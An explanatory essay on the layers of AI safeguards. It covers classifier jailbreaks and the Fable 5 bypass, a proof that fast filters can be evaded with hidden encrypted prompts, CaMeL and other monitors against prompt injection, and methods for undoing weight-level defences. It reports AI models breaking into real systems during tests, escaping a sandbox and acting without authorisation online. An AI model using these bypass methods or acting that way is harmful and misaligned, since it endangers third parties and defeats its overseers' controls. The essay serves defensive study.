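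Jailbreaks took longer to find in Anthropic's bounties, though the times did not rise steadily. Four jailbreaks against the rebuilt first generation got answers to all eight questions in at least half the usual detail, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. These times support only a rough claim that a break takes days of skilled work, because there were so few cases and attackers reported their own hours.

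Automation could make even that claim out of date. In February 2026 the UK institute, AISI, announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, which it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker sees only whether the system blocks an input. Once someone has built such a tool, each break may take far fewer skilled hours. A company could respond by looking for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers, since an attacker would presumably need to do that to learn anything.

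### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with its strongest classifiers so far. It also offered the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity organisations as Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When they flagged a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it instead. A false alarm therefore inconvenienced the user less than a refusal would have, and Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many more requests. According to the launch announcement, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

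It also says that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first test. Reports of bypasses followed almost at once. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one hacker's claim, which the company rejected. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty firm 0DIN worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The model's suspension cut that test short, so 11 is a minimum and the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

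Franco (2026) ran a larger automated campaign against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and concluded that both models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Fable 5's special classifiers covered only a few subjects, so a successful attack on any other subject would count against its refusal training, not the classifiers.

The report that mattered most came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models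 for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

### How serious was the bypass?

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government had overreacted. By her account in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. They then asked it to fix the code instead, and through several manual steps turned the results into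 scripts that test whether the fixes work.

Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work. Programmers have to find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and a model that can't help with this is a worse tool for defenders. She adds that export controls on American models don't affect foreign or downloadable ones with similar abilities. Anthropic's own tests support part of her case. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

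But a bypass with minor consequences can still reveal a weakness in the classifier. Fable 5 refused a task under one description and did much of it under another. The exploit code is also harder to excuse than the repairs. Anthropic's description of the safeguards lists exploit development among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, though Anthropic also acknowledges there that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a security patch. The classifiers missed something they were supposed to catch, although an attacker could have got the same thing elsewhere.

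Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that would settle such cases based on what the attacker gains. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on the extra capability a jailbreak provides, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that scores 0 for extra capability scores 0 overall. The Amazon bypass would probably score very low. The scale is a sensible way to decide which report to deal with first, but it makes the scope of a safety claim depend on what other companies' models can do that month.

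The 99% figure measures resistance to one known technique. Anthropic trained the new classifier to block that technique, so the test resembles the fixed attacks that made earlier defences look stronger than they were. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also said on June 30 that it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Neither statement indicates how much effort an attacker would need to get around the new classifier.

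Moussouris had predicted that any fix would mostly hinder defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she cites the extra false alarms as proof. They do confirm that the fix had a drawback, but without a published false-alarm rate, nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether that drawback outweighs its benefit. Anthropic has since moved on to Claude Fable 5.2, and the June results may not hold for the newer model and whatever classifiers now guard it.

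### A proof that some filters must fail

The evidence so far comes from attacks that people have tried. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that run much faster than the model. For any source of varied, harmless prompts, it shows how to construct a model and a set of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the harmless ones.

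The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The standard version asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which is the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who knows only n has to do ten squarings one after another, keeping the remainder each time: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. They can replace the exponent, 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and 2⁴ gives 16 immediately. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t is enormous.

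The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker gives them to a program that writes harmless prompts and uses random digits to choose its words, so the resulting prompt looks ordinary. The constructed model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it cannot block such prompts without blocking harmless ones too.

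The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model, lets nearly all harmless prompts through, and can't use the model's weights or activations when it judges a prompt. The speed assumption is realistic because companies want cheap classifiers. Another version of the abstract states it as a condition of the main result. Two further theorems also cover slower filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

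The least realistic premise is the model itself, which Ball and colleagues concede may behave in a contrived way because it has to recognise and decode the hidden message. The theorem proves that such a model can exist, but not that Claude or any other current model is one. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that let a thief steal more than $60 million in 2016. That is a fair warning about future models, but the drop in accuracy on GPQA Diamond suggests that current models struggle with even much simpler disguises.

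The main theorem also assumes that the filter reads only the prompt. If the model decodes a hidden request and then answers in plain English, a classifier that reads the whole exchange can still catch the answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for filters that read both the prompt and the response, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But in that theorem, the model hides the harm in its output so well that no efficient program can find it. A novice who wanted instructions for a weapon would also need some kind of key to read them. The theorem better fits dangers such as a business plan whose harmful effects appear only when someone carries it out.

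Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. A probe reads the model's activations, so it isn't outside in their sense, and a model that decodes a hidden request has to represent it somewhere in its calculations. Their theorem therefore doesn't prove that the probe in the first stage of Anthropic's final system must fail, but the probe's measured resistance is still not a guarantee.

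## Permissions and other rules outside the model

This layer is the code that controls where data may go, which actions may run and who may use the model, without relying on any model's judgement. Its rules apply to things a program can check exactly, such as the account that will receive a payment, whereas a classifier has to estimate whether text is harmful and will sometimes be wrong. A safety guarantee at this layer is a claim that certain actions or data transfers will not happen, whatever the model writes.

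*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a claim of this kind. Its monitor intercepts each action before it takes effect and computes

M(e, τ) = allow if the rules permit e after τ, and deny otherwise

where e is the proposed action and τ is the list of actions so far. Suppose the rules allow three emails per task. An attacker who takes control of the model can make it propose a thousand, but the program will send only three. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. It does assume that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly identifies each one.

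Rules outside the model can protect against harmful actions much better than against harmful explanations. If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, its only action is to display an answer, which is what a chatbot is for. A program can check the answer's length, format and recipient, but not whether it would help someone make a weapon. A developer could get a real guarantee by removing free text. For example, a bank's assistant that can only choose among 50 prewritten replies will never explain how to grow a pathogen, but it wouldn't be much use as a general chatbot.

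### The reference monitor

Computer scientists call the code that makes these decisions a *reference monitor*. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must meet three conditions: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

*Always invoked* means that no action can bypass the monitor. If an agent has an email tool and a command line that can also send email, a rule on the email tool alone doesn't stop the agent from sending email through the command line. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM that meets this condition by being the only connection between a model and its tools. This holds only if whoever installs ARM leaves no other connection open.

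The monitor also has to determine what each intercepted action would do. According to *Tether* (2026), existing monitors for agents assume that each action is a structured request with a clear meaning and target. A terminal command may be much less clear, since its effect can depend on the contents of a script it runs. Tether uses one component to work out what a command does and another, with formally verified code, to apply the rules. A correct rule can still give the wrong result if the first component misinterprets the command.

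The *tamper-proof* condition rules out instructions in the prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that such an instruction reaches the model through the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, so the text can override it. ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and the agent can't change ARM's rules. A coding agent that can edit its own permissions file would fail the tamper-proof condition, however good the rules in the file were.

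A language model can't serve as the monitor, because a monitor must be small enough to verify and nobody can check billions of weights the way they can check a short program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, so security depends on the operating system, the isolation around the agent, the policy and the monitor.

Many commercial agents don't follow this design. *Tether* reports that they often have a second language model review each command before it runs. That reviewer is a learned classifier and can misjudge a command. Ma and colleagues tested a defence called DRIFT, which restricts an agent to a planned series of actions but also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Their adaptive attack raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to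 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rates are still low, but the increases show that an attacker can gain something by adapting to the learned part.

A monitor that meets all three conditions can still enforce a bad policy. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, how to check that a policy captures what the user wanted is an open research problem. This is hard partly because the right decision may depend on how a request arose. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets rules refer to this history, including who approved an action. *Kairos* (2026) lets the monitor hold an action and decide later. For example, an email could wait in an outbox while the agent keeps working, and the monitor would notify the agent if it later blocked the email.

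### How CaMeL handles a malicious email

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known attempt to apply these ideas to prompt injection. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, while other defences add warnings to the prompt or train the model to ignore hidden instructions.

The following example adapts one from *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him the sales figures. The latest email comes from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction to send the figures to an outside address.

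1. A *privileged model* reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the email.

```
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment="sales_figures")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and tags the email as untrusted.
3. A *quarantined model* reads the email and looks for Bob's address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its answer. The attacker could still trick it into returning the outside address.
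4. The interpreter tags that address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. The outside address isn't on the user's list, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

In 2023, Willison proposed the split between two models, without the tags. With his design, the attacker couldn't have made the assistant delete files or forward the whole inbox, because the plan includes neither action, but the sales figures would still have gone to the wrong address. CaMeL's tags, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities, record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

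The policy's protection depends on the user's list and attention. If the attacker controls an address already on the list, the interpreter will send the figures without requesting approval. If the real Bob isn't on the list, a legitimate email produces the same approval request as the attacker's, and someone who sees twenty such requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

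### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls CaMeL's central property *control-flow integrity*, which means that an agent can only follow a plan made from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text may affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This is a guarantee in the full sense because it holds however cleverly the attacker words the hidden instruction.

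The protection for data has weaker support. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no comparable theorem for how it tracks information, and they found two leaks. One occurs when a secret makes the program skip a change to a variable. CaMeL would have tagged the variable as secret if the change had happened. Instead, the variable keeps its old value and its public tag, even though its value now reveals something about the secret.

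The other leak is in the code that retries failed plans. Whether CaMeL's policies block a plan can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data. One such leak matters little, but many retries could reveal the whole secret one fact at a time.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. They prove a form of *noninterference*, meaning that changing untrusted data can't change the probabilities of the agent's visible actions, except by making the program fail to finish. A programmer can make exceptions by explicitly marking data as trusted, so a reviewer at least knows where to look for mistakes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

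CaMeL also leaves some dangers out of its threat model. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that it trusts the user's request, even though someone may have tricked the user into pasting it. For the same reason, CaMeL offers no protection against a user who wants help with a crime. Tallam and Miller add that it doesn't inspect the text it shows to people, so its summary of a document could repeat a malicious instruction, which the reader may follow. Information can also leak without appearing in any message. If a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can work out the number by counting the visits.

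### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's security results are very good, but reports of how well it completes ordinary tasks vary widely. Tallam and Miller give its completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs ordinary tasks about as well as an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower completion rate after rerunning the released code, adapted to a common test. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rule-based Progent.

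The adaptation may account for some of that difference, but other tests also found large drops in task completion. Among the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Garby and colleagues found that turning on its policy checks halved its completion rate on the banking tasks. Some tests leave the policies off, which matters when reading their results because CaMeL would then still protect the plan but wouldn't stop the sales figures from going to the attacker's address.

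Many failures occur because the planner has to fix its plan before it sees any data. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. The agent's actions depend on the list, which CaMeL's planner never reads. An ordinary agent could read the list and act on it, but an attacker who could edit the list could then control the agent. Better planning can't fully remove this conflict, because the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in text that CaMeL doesn't trust. Some researchers openly accept the loss of capability. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

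CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The smaller drop is encouraging, since a better planner can anticipate more of what might happen, but it is still large.

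### Checking the plan first

CaMeL checks each action just before it runs, so it can discover a problem late. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security assistant that may disconnect a computer from the network only after the response team approves. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL might do an hour of analysis before it reaches the forbidden action.

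CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running any of it. It converts the plan into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program, and uses an established verification tool to examine every possible path. A rule can forbid an event or require that one always happens eventually, such as closing an incident ticket. If the tool finds a path that breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of that path and requests a new plan. The method treats a loop as if it might repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL's usual checks still run afterwards, because some facts, such as the actual recipient of an email, aren't known in advance.

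### Agents that click and agents that delegate

Rules work best when an action has a clear meaning, such as "send this file to this address." A click at a given point on the screen could do anything from closing a window to deleting an account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear there. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo.

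The adapted system reportedly kept up to 57% of a strong model's performance when a task counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system completed 62 of 109 tasks by that measure but only 31 on the first attempt, so a user who gets one try should expect a much larger loss.

The attacker can't add actions to these plans but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. For example, if a plan includes a step to close any cookie notice, an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click on it. The click is part of the approved plan, so the attack succeeds without breaking the guarantee about the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that compare the model's reading of the screen with other evidence, and their attacks got past both.

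Teams of agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which a coordinator had one agent read job applications from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the coordinator passed on in its message to the sending agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planner handled the instruction as a trusted request, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

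The agents were individually secure by CaMeL's definition, but the team wasn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general under mild assumptions. If a team has any source of untrusted data, some request from the user will let that data affect the team's plan. Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, and the receiving planner can't read the data. They compared the designs using 949 attacked tasks for each model:

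| Model | Attacks succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are weak evidence by themselves, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark and all of them failed against GPT-5.5 even with no defence. The better evidence is that every attack that got past individual CaMeL used the gap between agents, which multi-CaMeL closes by design. However, multi-CaMeL builds on the original interpreter and has the same problem with skipped changes, so the current code may not always enforce the separation this argument depends on.

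### Who may use the model

Rules can also limit who may use a model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, only to a small group of partners, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company kept this split for version 5.2 in November 2026 and used the announcement to invite organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

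This arrangement helps with requests that classifiers handle badly. A defender and a criminal can use the same words to ask for a flaw to be found in some software, so reading the request more carefully may not help. An access rule relies instead on what the company learned about the customer beforehand. The program can check exactly whether an account is on the list, but people still have to decide who belongs on it. An approved organisation could also have a dishonest employee or lose a password.

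Access rules can use only facts the service can check. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so the export controls of June 2026 forced it to suspend both models for everyone.

The shared base model also limits what the split can guarantee. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, but classifiers restrict what its users can get from it. Someone who gets past those classifiers could get much of the help that Anthropic reserves for approved customers. The access rule for Mythos therefore keeps its abilities from unapproved people only if Fable's other safeguards hold.

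### When the rule isn't there

A rule gives no protection if someone forgets to switch it on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during safety tests. Each model was told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

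Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another incident, a model broke into a real company during four runs of the same test and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's production data.

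The sentence about internet access was only part of a prompt, and it was false. It may have made things worse, since the models repeatedly reasoned that the real systems they found must be part of the simulation. A working network rule would have blocked the connections whatever the models believed. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

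In Anderson's terms, the monitor wasn't always invoked, because the machines had an uncontrolled path to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed the open connection, and Anthropic acknowledges they could have checked the internet paths before testing and watched the logs in real time. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group that also had internet access.

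Anthropic had started that review because of a different kind of failure at OpenAI. Several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a third kind of case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Checking the configuration for connections left open by mistake wouldn't have helped. The testers needed a narrower rule about what the model could do with its access.

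Misconfiguration is the easiest of these failures to prevent. Before each test, a short script on the machine could try to reach several outside addresses and cancel the run if any of them responded. This check would catch a connection that someone had left open, and it would take almost no time or computing power. It wouldn't reveal an unknown flaw like the one at OpenAI, and it could miss an unusual route to the internet.

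## Why some layers hold and others do not

The safeguards that have lasted best are ordinary program checks on an agent's actions. Pretraining filters have been harder to undo than unlearning, while refusal training and defences against harmful fine-tuning have mostly failed against people who hold the weights. Classifiers on hosted services now take much longer to break, but people still break them. Four premises explain most of this record:

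1. The defender commits to a safeguard first, and the attacker chooses an attack afterwards.
2. A safeguard cannot bind someone who can rewrite or delete it.
3. A safeguard that learned from examples makes errors, and cheap, repeated feedback helps an attacker find them.
4. If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, an attacker has to supply it, which costs more than uncovering knowledge the model already has.

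Which layer can carry a guarantee depends on the attacker's access. Learned safeguards can offer resistance but not a guarantee, even against someone who can only send queries, because an attacker who can choose an attack after seeing the defense will use whichever works best. Only written rules could carry a guarantee against that attacker. Someone who holds the weights can remove both the rules and the classifiers. The only obstacle they can't simply delete is the model's lack of knowledge, and even that may not be enough for a guarantee.

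### The defender commits first

Once a developer releases a model's weights, the attacker controls every later update. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer can't solve this by preparing for longer attacks, because the attacker can see the result and train for even longer. They cite earlier advice from researchers on image classifiers, who could think of few realistic attackers able to run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. Someone who downloads a model in 2026 can also attack the same weights in 2029, with better methods and cheaper hardware.

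A defender who commits before the attacker doesn't always lose. Randomized smoothing has a proof. VAA doesn't, but it kept Zephyr's harmfulness low in every run by Zloczower and colleagues, although they used only one dataset and one training objective.

A company that hosts its model can also keep changing its defenses as attackers adapt. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier less than three weeks after suspending it. The first premise therefore applies fully only to released weights. However, patching a hosted model can't take back an answer that an attacker already has.

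### Safeguards an attacker can rewrite

Deleting a classifier takes no skill, but a safeguard inside the weights is harder to remove because those weights also store the model's useful abilities. A developer might hope to make the safeguard and the abilities inseparable. Rosati and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with SpecDef, a method that leaves a model's answers almost unchanged but makes the model very hard to train.

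Suppose a toy model's output is a × b × x, with a and b both equal to 1. If the developer changes a to 10,000 and b to 0.0001, every output stays the same. But the output is now 10,000 times more sensitive to changes in b, so a training step of the usual size moves it far from the correct value.

SpecDef does this to a few of a model's network layers. With a multiplier of 10,000, ordinary training wrecked a version of Llama 3.1 8B in about 10 steps at all five learning rates tested, before the model had relearned any dangerous biology. Ten earlier safeguards had failed the same test. Even with much larger multipliers, SpecDef changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than a point.

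That is impressive resistance, but Rosati and colleagues also prove how cheaply an attacker who understands the method can undo it. Let M be the largest factor by which any network layer can stretch its input. An attacker who makes the network up to k times deeper can reduce that factor to

M^(1/k)

With M = 10,000, doubling the depth reduces the factor to 100, and quadrupling it reduces the factor to 10. If the developer squares M to 100 million, the attacker needs eight times the original depth to reach 10, only twice the depth needed when M was 10,000. As the developer raises M, the depth the attacker needs grows far more slowly than M.

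The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down. It doesn't cover defences that rely on the model lacking knowledge, because an attacker who can write anything into the weights still has to know what to write.

### Errors that feedback can find

Suppose a classifier misses one disguised request in 1,000. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99%. A skilled attacker should do better, because they can learn something from each blocked attempt.

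The claim that learned safeguards always make errors is a generalisation from experience. The proof that some fast filters must fail concerns specially constructed models, and randomized smoothing guarantees that a learned classifier's output stays the same within a small radius of an input. But nobody appears to have a comparable guarantee for classifying text as harmful or harmless.

The operator of a hosted service can make feedback harder to get. If it closes an account after 20 blocked requests, an attacker facing the same classifier has about a 2% chance of success per account and will need around 50 accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires an identity check, but not if accounts are free.

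Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that identifying misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account together instead of judging each alone, and may also have evidence from the attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people.

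Closing accounts that reach a limit on blocked requests helps more against some harms than others. A fraudster who needs the model every day loses most of the benefit when the company closes the account, but someone who needed one set of instructions for a pathogen may already have them. Because the limit is a written rule, the company can guarantee that no account will exceed it, but not that the requests it let through were harmless.

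### Knowledge an attacker has to supply

Rosati and colleagues also compared a filtered model with models whose developers had tried to hide or remove knowledge after training. They counted the training steps each model needed to pass 60% on the WMDP biology questions. At the highest learning rate, ordinary Llama 3.1 8B needed 10 steps, nine versions of it with unlearning or similar safeguards needed between 20 and 66, and the strongly filtered model from Deep Ignorance needed 126. At a lower learning rate, the nine versions passed 60% within 70 steps on average, while the filtered model had reached only 47.6% when the test ended at 510 steps.

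This supports the premise, but the comparison is imperfect. The filtered model is not a version of Llama, and it may learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the filter. The 60% target is also higher than the 50% at which Deep Ignorance stopped training its unfiltered model, so the attack probably did more than restore what the filter had removed. And 126 steps is far fewer than the 10,000 that the filtered models withstood in Deep Ignorance, which used questions that are harder to guess. Filtering did better than the alternatives in both tests, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

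An attacker can also supply knowledge through the prompt, as the Deep Ignorance tests showed, and pasting in a document takes almost no effort. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, adds that a large model might work out dangerous knowledge by combining harmless facts.

These objections seriously weaken the fourth premise for capable models. The attacker may not need to do any training, and filtering will protect people less as models get better at reading and reasoning.

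### Whether raising the cost is enough

Siddiqui and colleagues accept that developers may never remove dangerous abilities perfectly. They argue that it is still worth making attacks harder, because most realistic attackers have limited resources. This is a good reason to use an imperfect safeguard.

With a downloadable model, however, one attacker can pay to remove a safeguard for everyone. If removing it costs $10,000 and 1,000 people download the result, that comes to $10 each. The developer has to deter the best-funded attacker willing to share the result, which is much harder than deterring a typical attacker. People can share a jailbreak for a hosted model too, but the company can patch it.

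A safeguard could support a guarantee if breaking it took enough computation. Nasr and colleagues note that many security systems are safe only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They distinguish this from a defence that an attacker can overcome by running a cluster of GPUs for 24 hours. The published attacks on safeguards in model weights, including the longest one in Deep Ignorance, are much closer to the second case.

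### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses where in a system a function belongs, using the example of copying a file between computers without damage. A network can check every packet of data it carries, but the file can still be corrupted when a computer reads it from a disk or copies it in memory. The receiving application should therefore read the saved file back, calculate its checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file), and compare that with the original's. This check is needed however reliable the network is, so only the applications at the two ends can do the job "completely and correctly".

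The paper describes what happened at MIT when programmers relied on the network instead. The network checked data as it moved between gateway computers, but not while a gateway was storing it. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

Checks inside the network can still save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a 100-packet file arrives complete only 37% of the time and a 1,000-packet file almost never does. An application that could only resend the whole file would spend most of its time on failed transfers. Refusal training can have a similar role in a chat service, where it handles with little effort the people who ask for harmful content without trying to get around the refusal.

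Narayanan and Kapoor use similar reasoning to argue that defences against misuse should mainly sit outside the model. A phishing email may contain only an ordinary message about a deadline and a link to a malicious web page. A model without access to that page can't distinguish the email from legitimate business mail, but an email scanner can check the link. CaMeL's rule about recipients likewise works because the program has the information it needs, in this case the user's list of trusted addresses.

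The analogy with safety fails because both parties to a file transfer want the same result, whereas a chatbot's user may be the attacker. Clark later revisited the argument with Marjory Blumenthal in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (2011), where they note that the original version assumed trustworthy ends. They propose a "trust-to-trust" version, which places a function where the people relying on it can trust it to work properly.

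Clark and Blumenthal give the example of multiplayer games, which run largely on the company's servers, partly to stop players from cheating. A chat company can likewise enforce safeguards on its own server, but a downloaded model runs entirely on a machine that the attacker controls. Clark and Blumenthal also describe how music companies wanted manufacturers to build "trusted systems" that would stop owners from copying songs, and they ask who is supposed to trust such a system. Tamper-resistant weights have the same problem because they must enforce the developer's restrictions on someone else's computer.

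Network faults are also mostly accidental, so resending the data usually produces a good copy. But when someone is attacking a model, each retry gives the attacker another chance. A program can compare two checksums exactly, but there is no equally exact test for whether an explanation would help someone make a weapon. Perhaps no layer can prevent that kind of harm completely and correctly.

Saltzer and colleagues didn't treat their argument as an absolute rule. They thought a network might encrypt all its traffic to guard against a program that deliberately sends out information it shouldn't. This case is closer to AI safety than the file transfer is, because the untrustworthy part is at the end and the safeguard is in the middle.

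### Three deployments

Consider a developer who wants to stop a model from emailing customer records to strangers and from explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The best available claim depends on who runs the model:

| Deployment | Safeguards the attacker can't remove | Emailing customer records | Explaining how to grow a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Classifiers, probes and rules | Guarantee, if every email passes through the check | Measured resistance, with patches and bans |
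| Hosted fine-tuning | Classifiers, rules and limits on training | The same guarantee | Measured resistance of the whole service |
| Downloadable model | Only those on other people's systems | Guarantee only where the records' owner controls access | A rough cost of supplying missing knowledge |

On a chat service, the company runs everything. It can check each recipient against a list, and that check holds no matter what the model writes. It has no such rule for the pathogen, so it has to use classifiers, retrain them when someone gets past them, and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

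With **hosted fine-tuning**, customers can weaken any safeguard in the weights. The recipient check and the classifiers keep running because the provider serves the fine-tuned model. But the provider should retest any probe, since fine-tuning changes the activations the probe reads.

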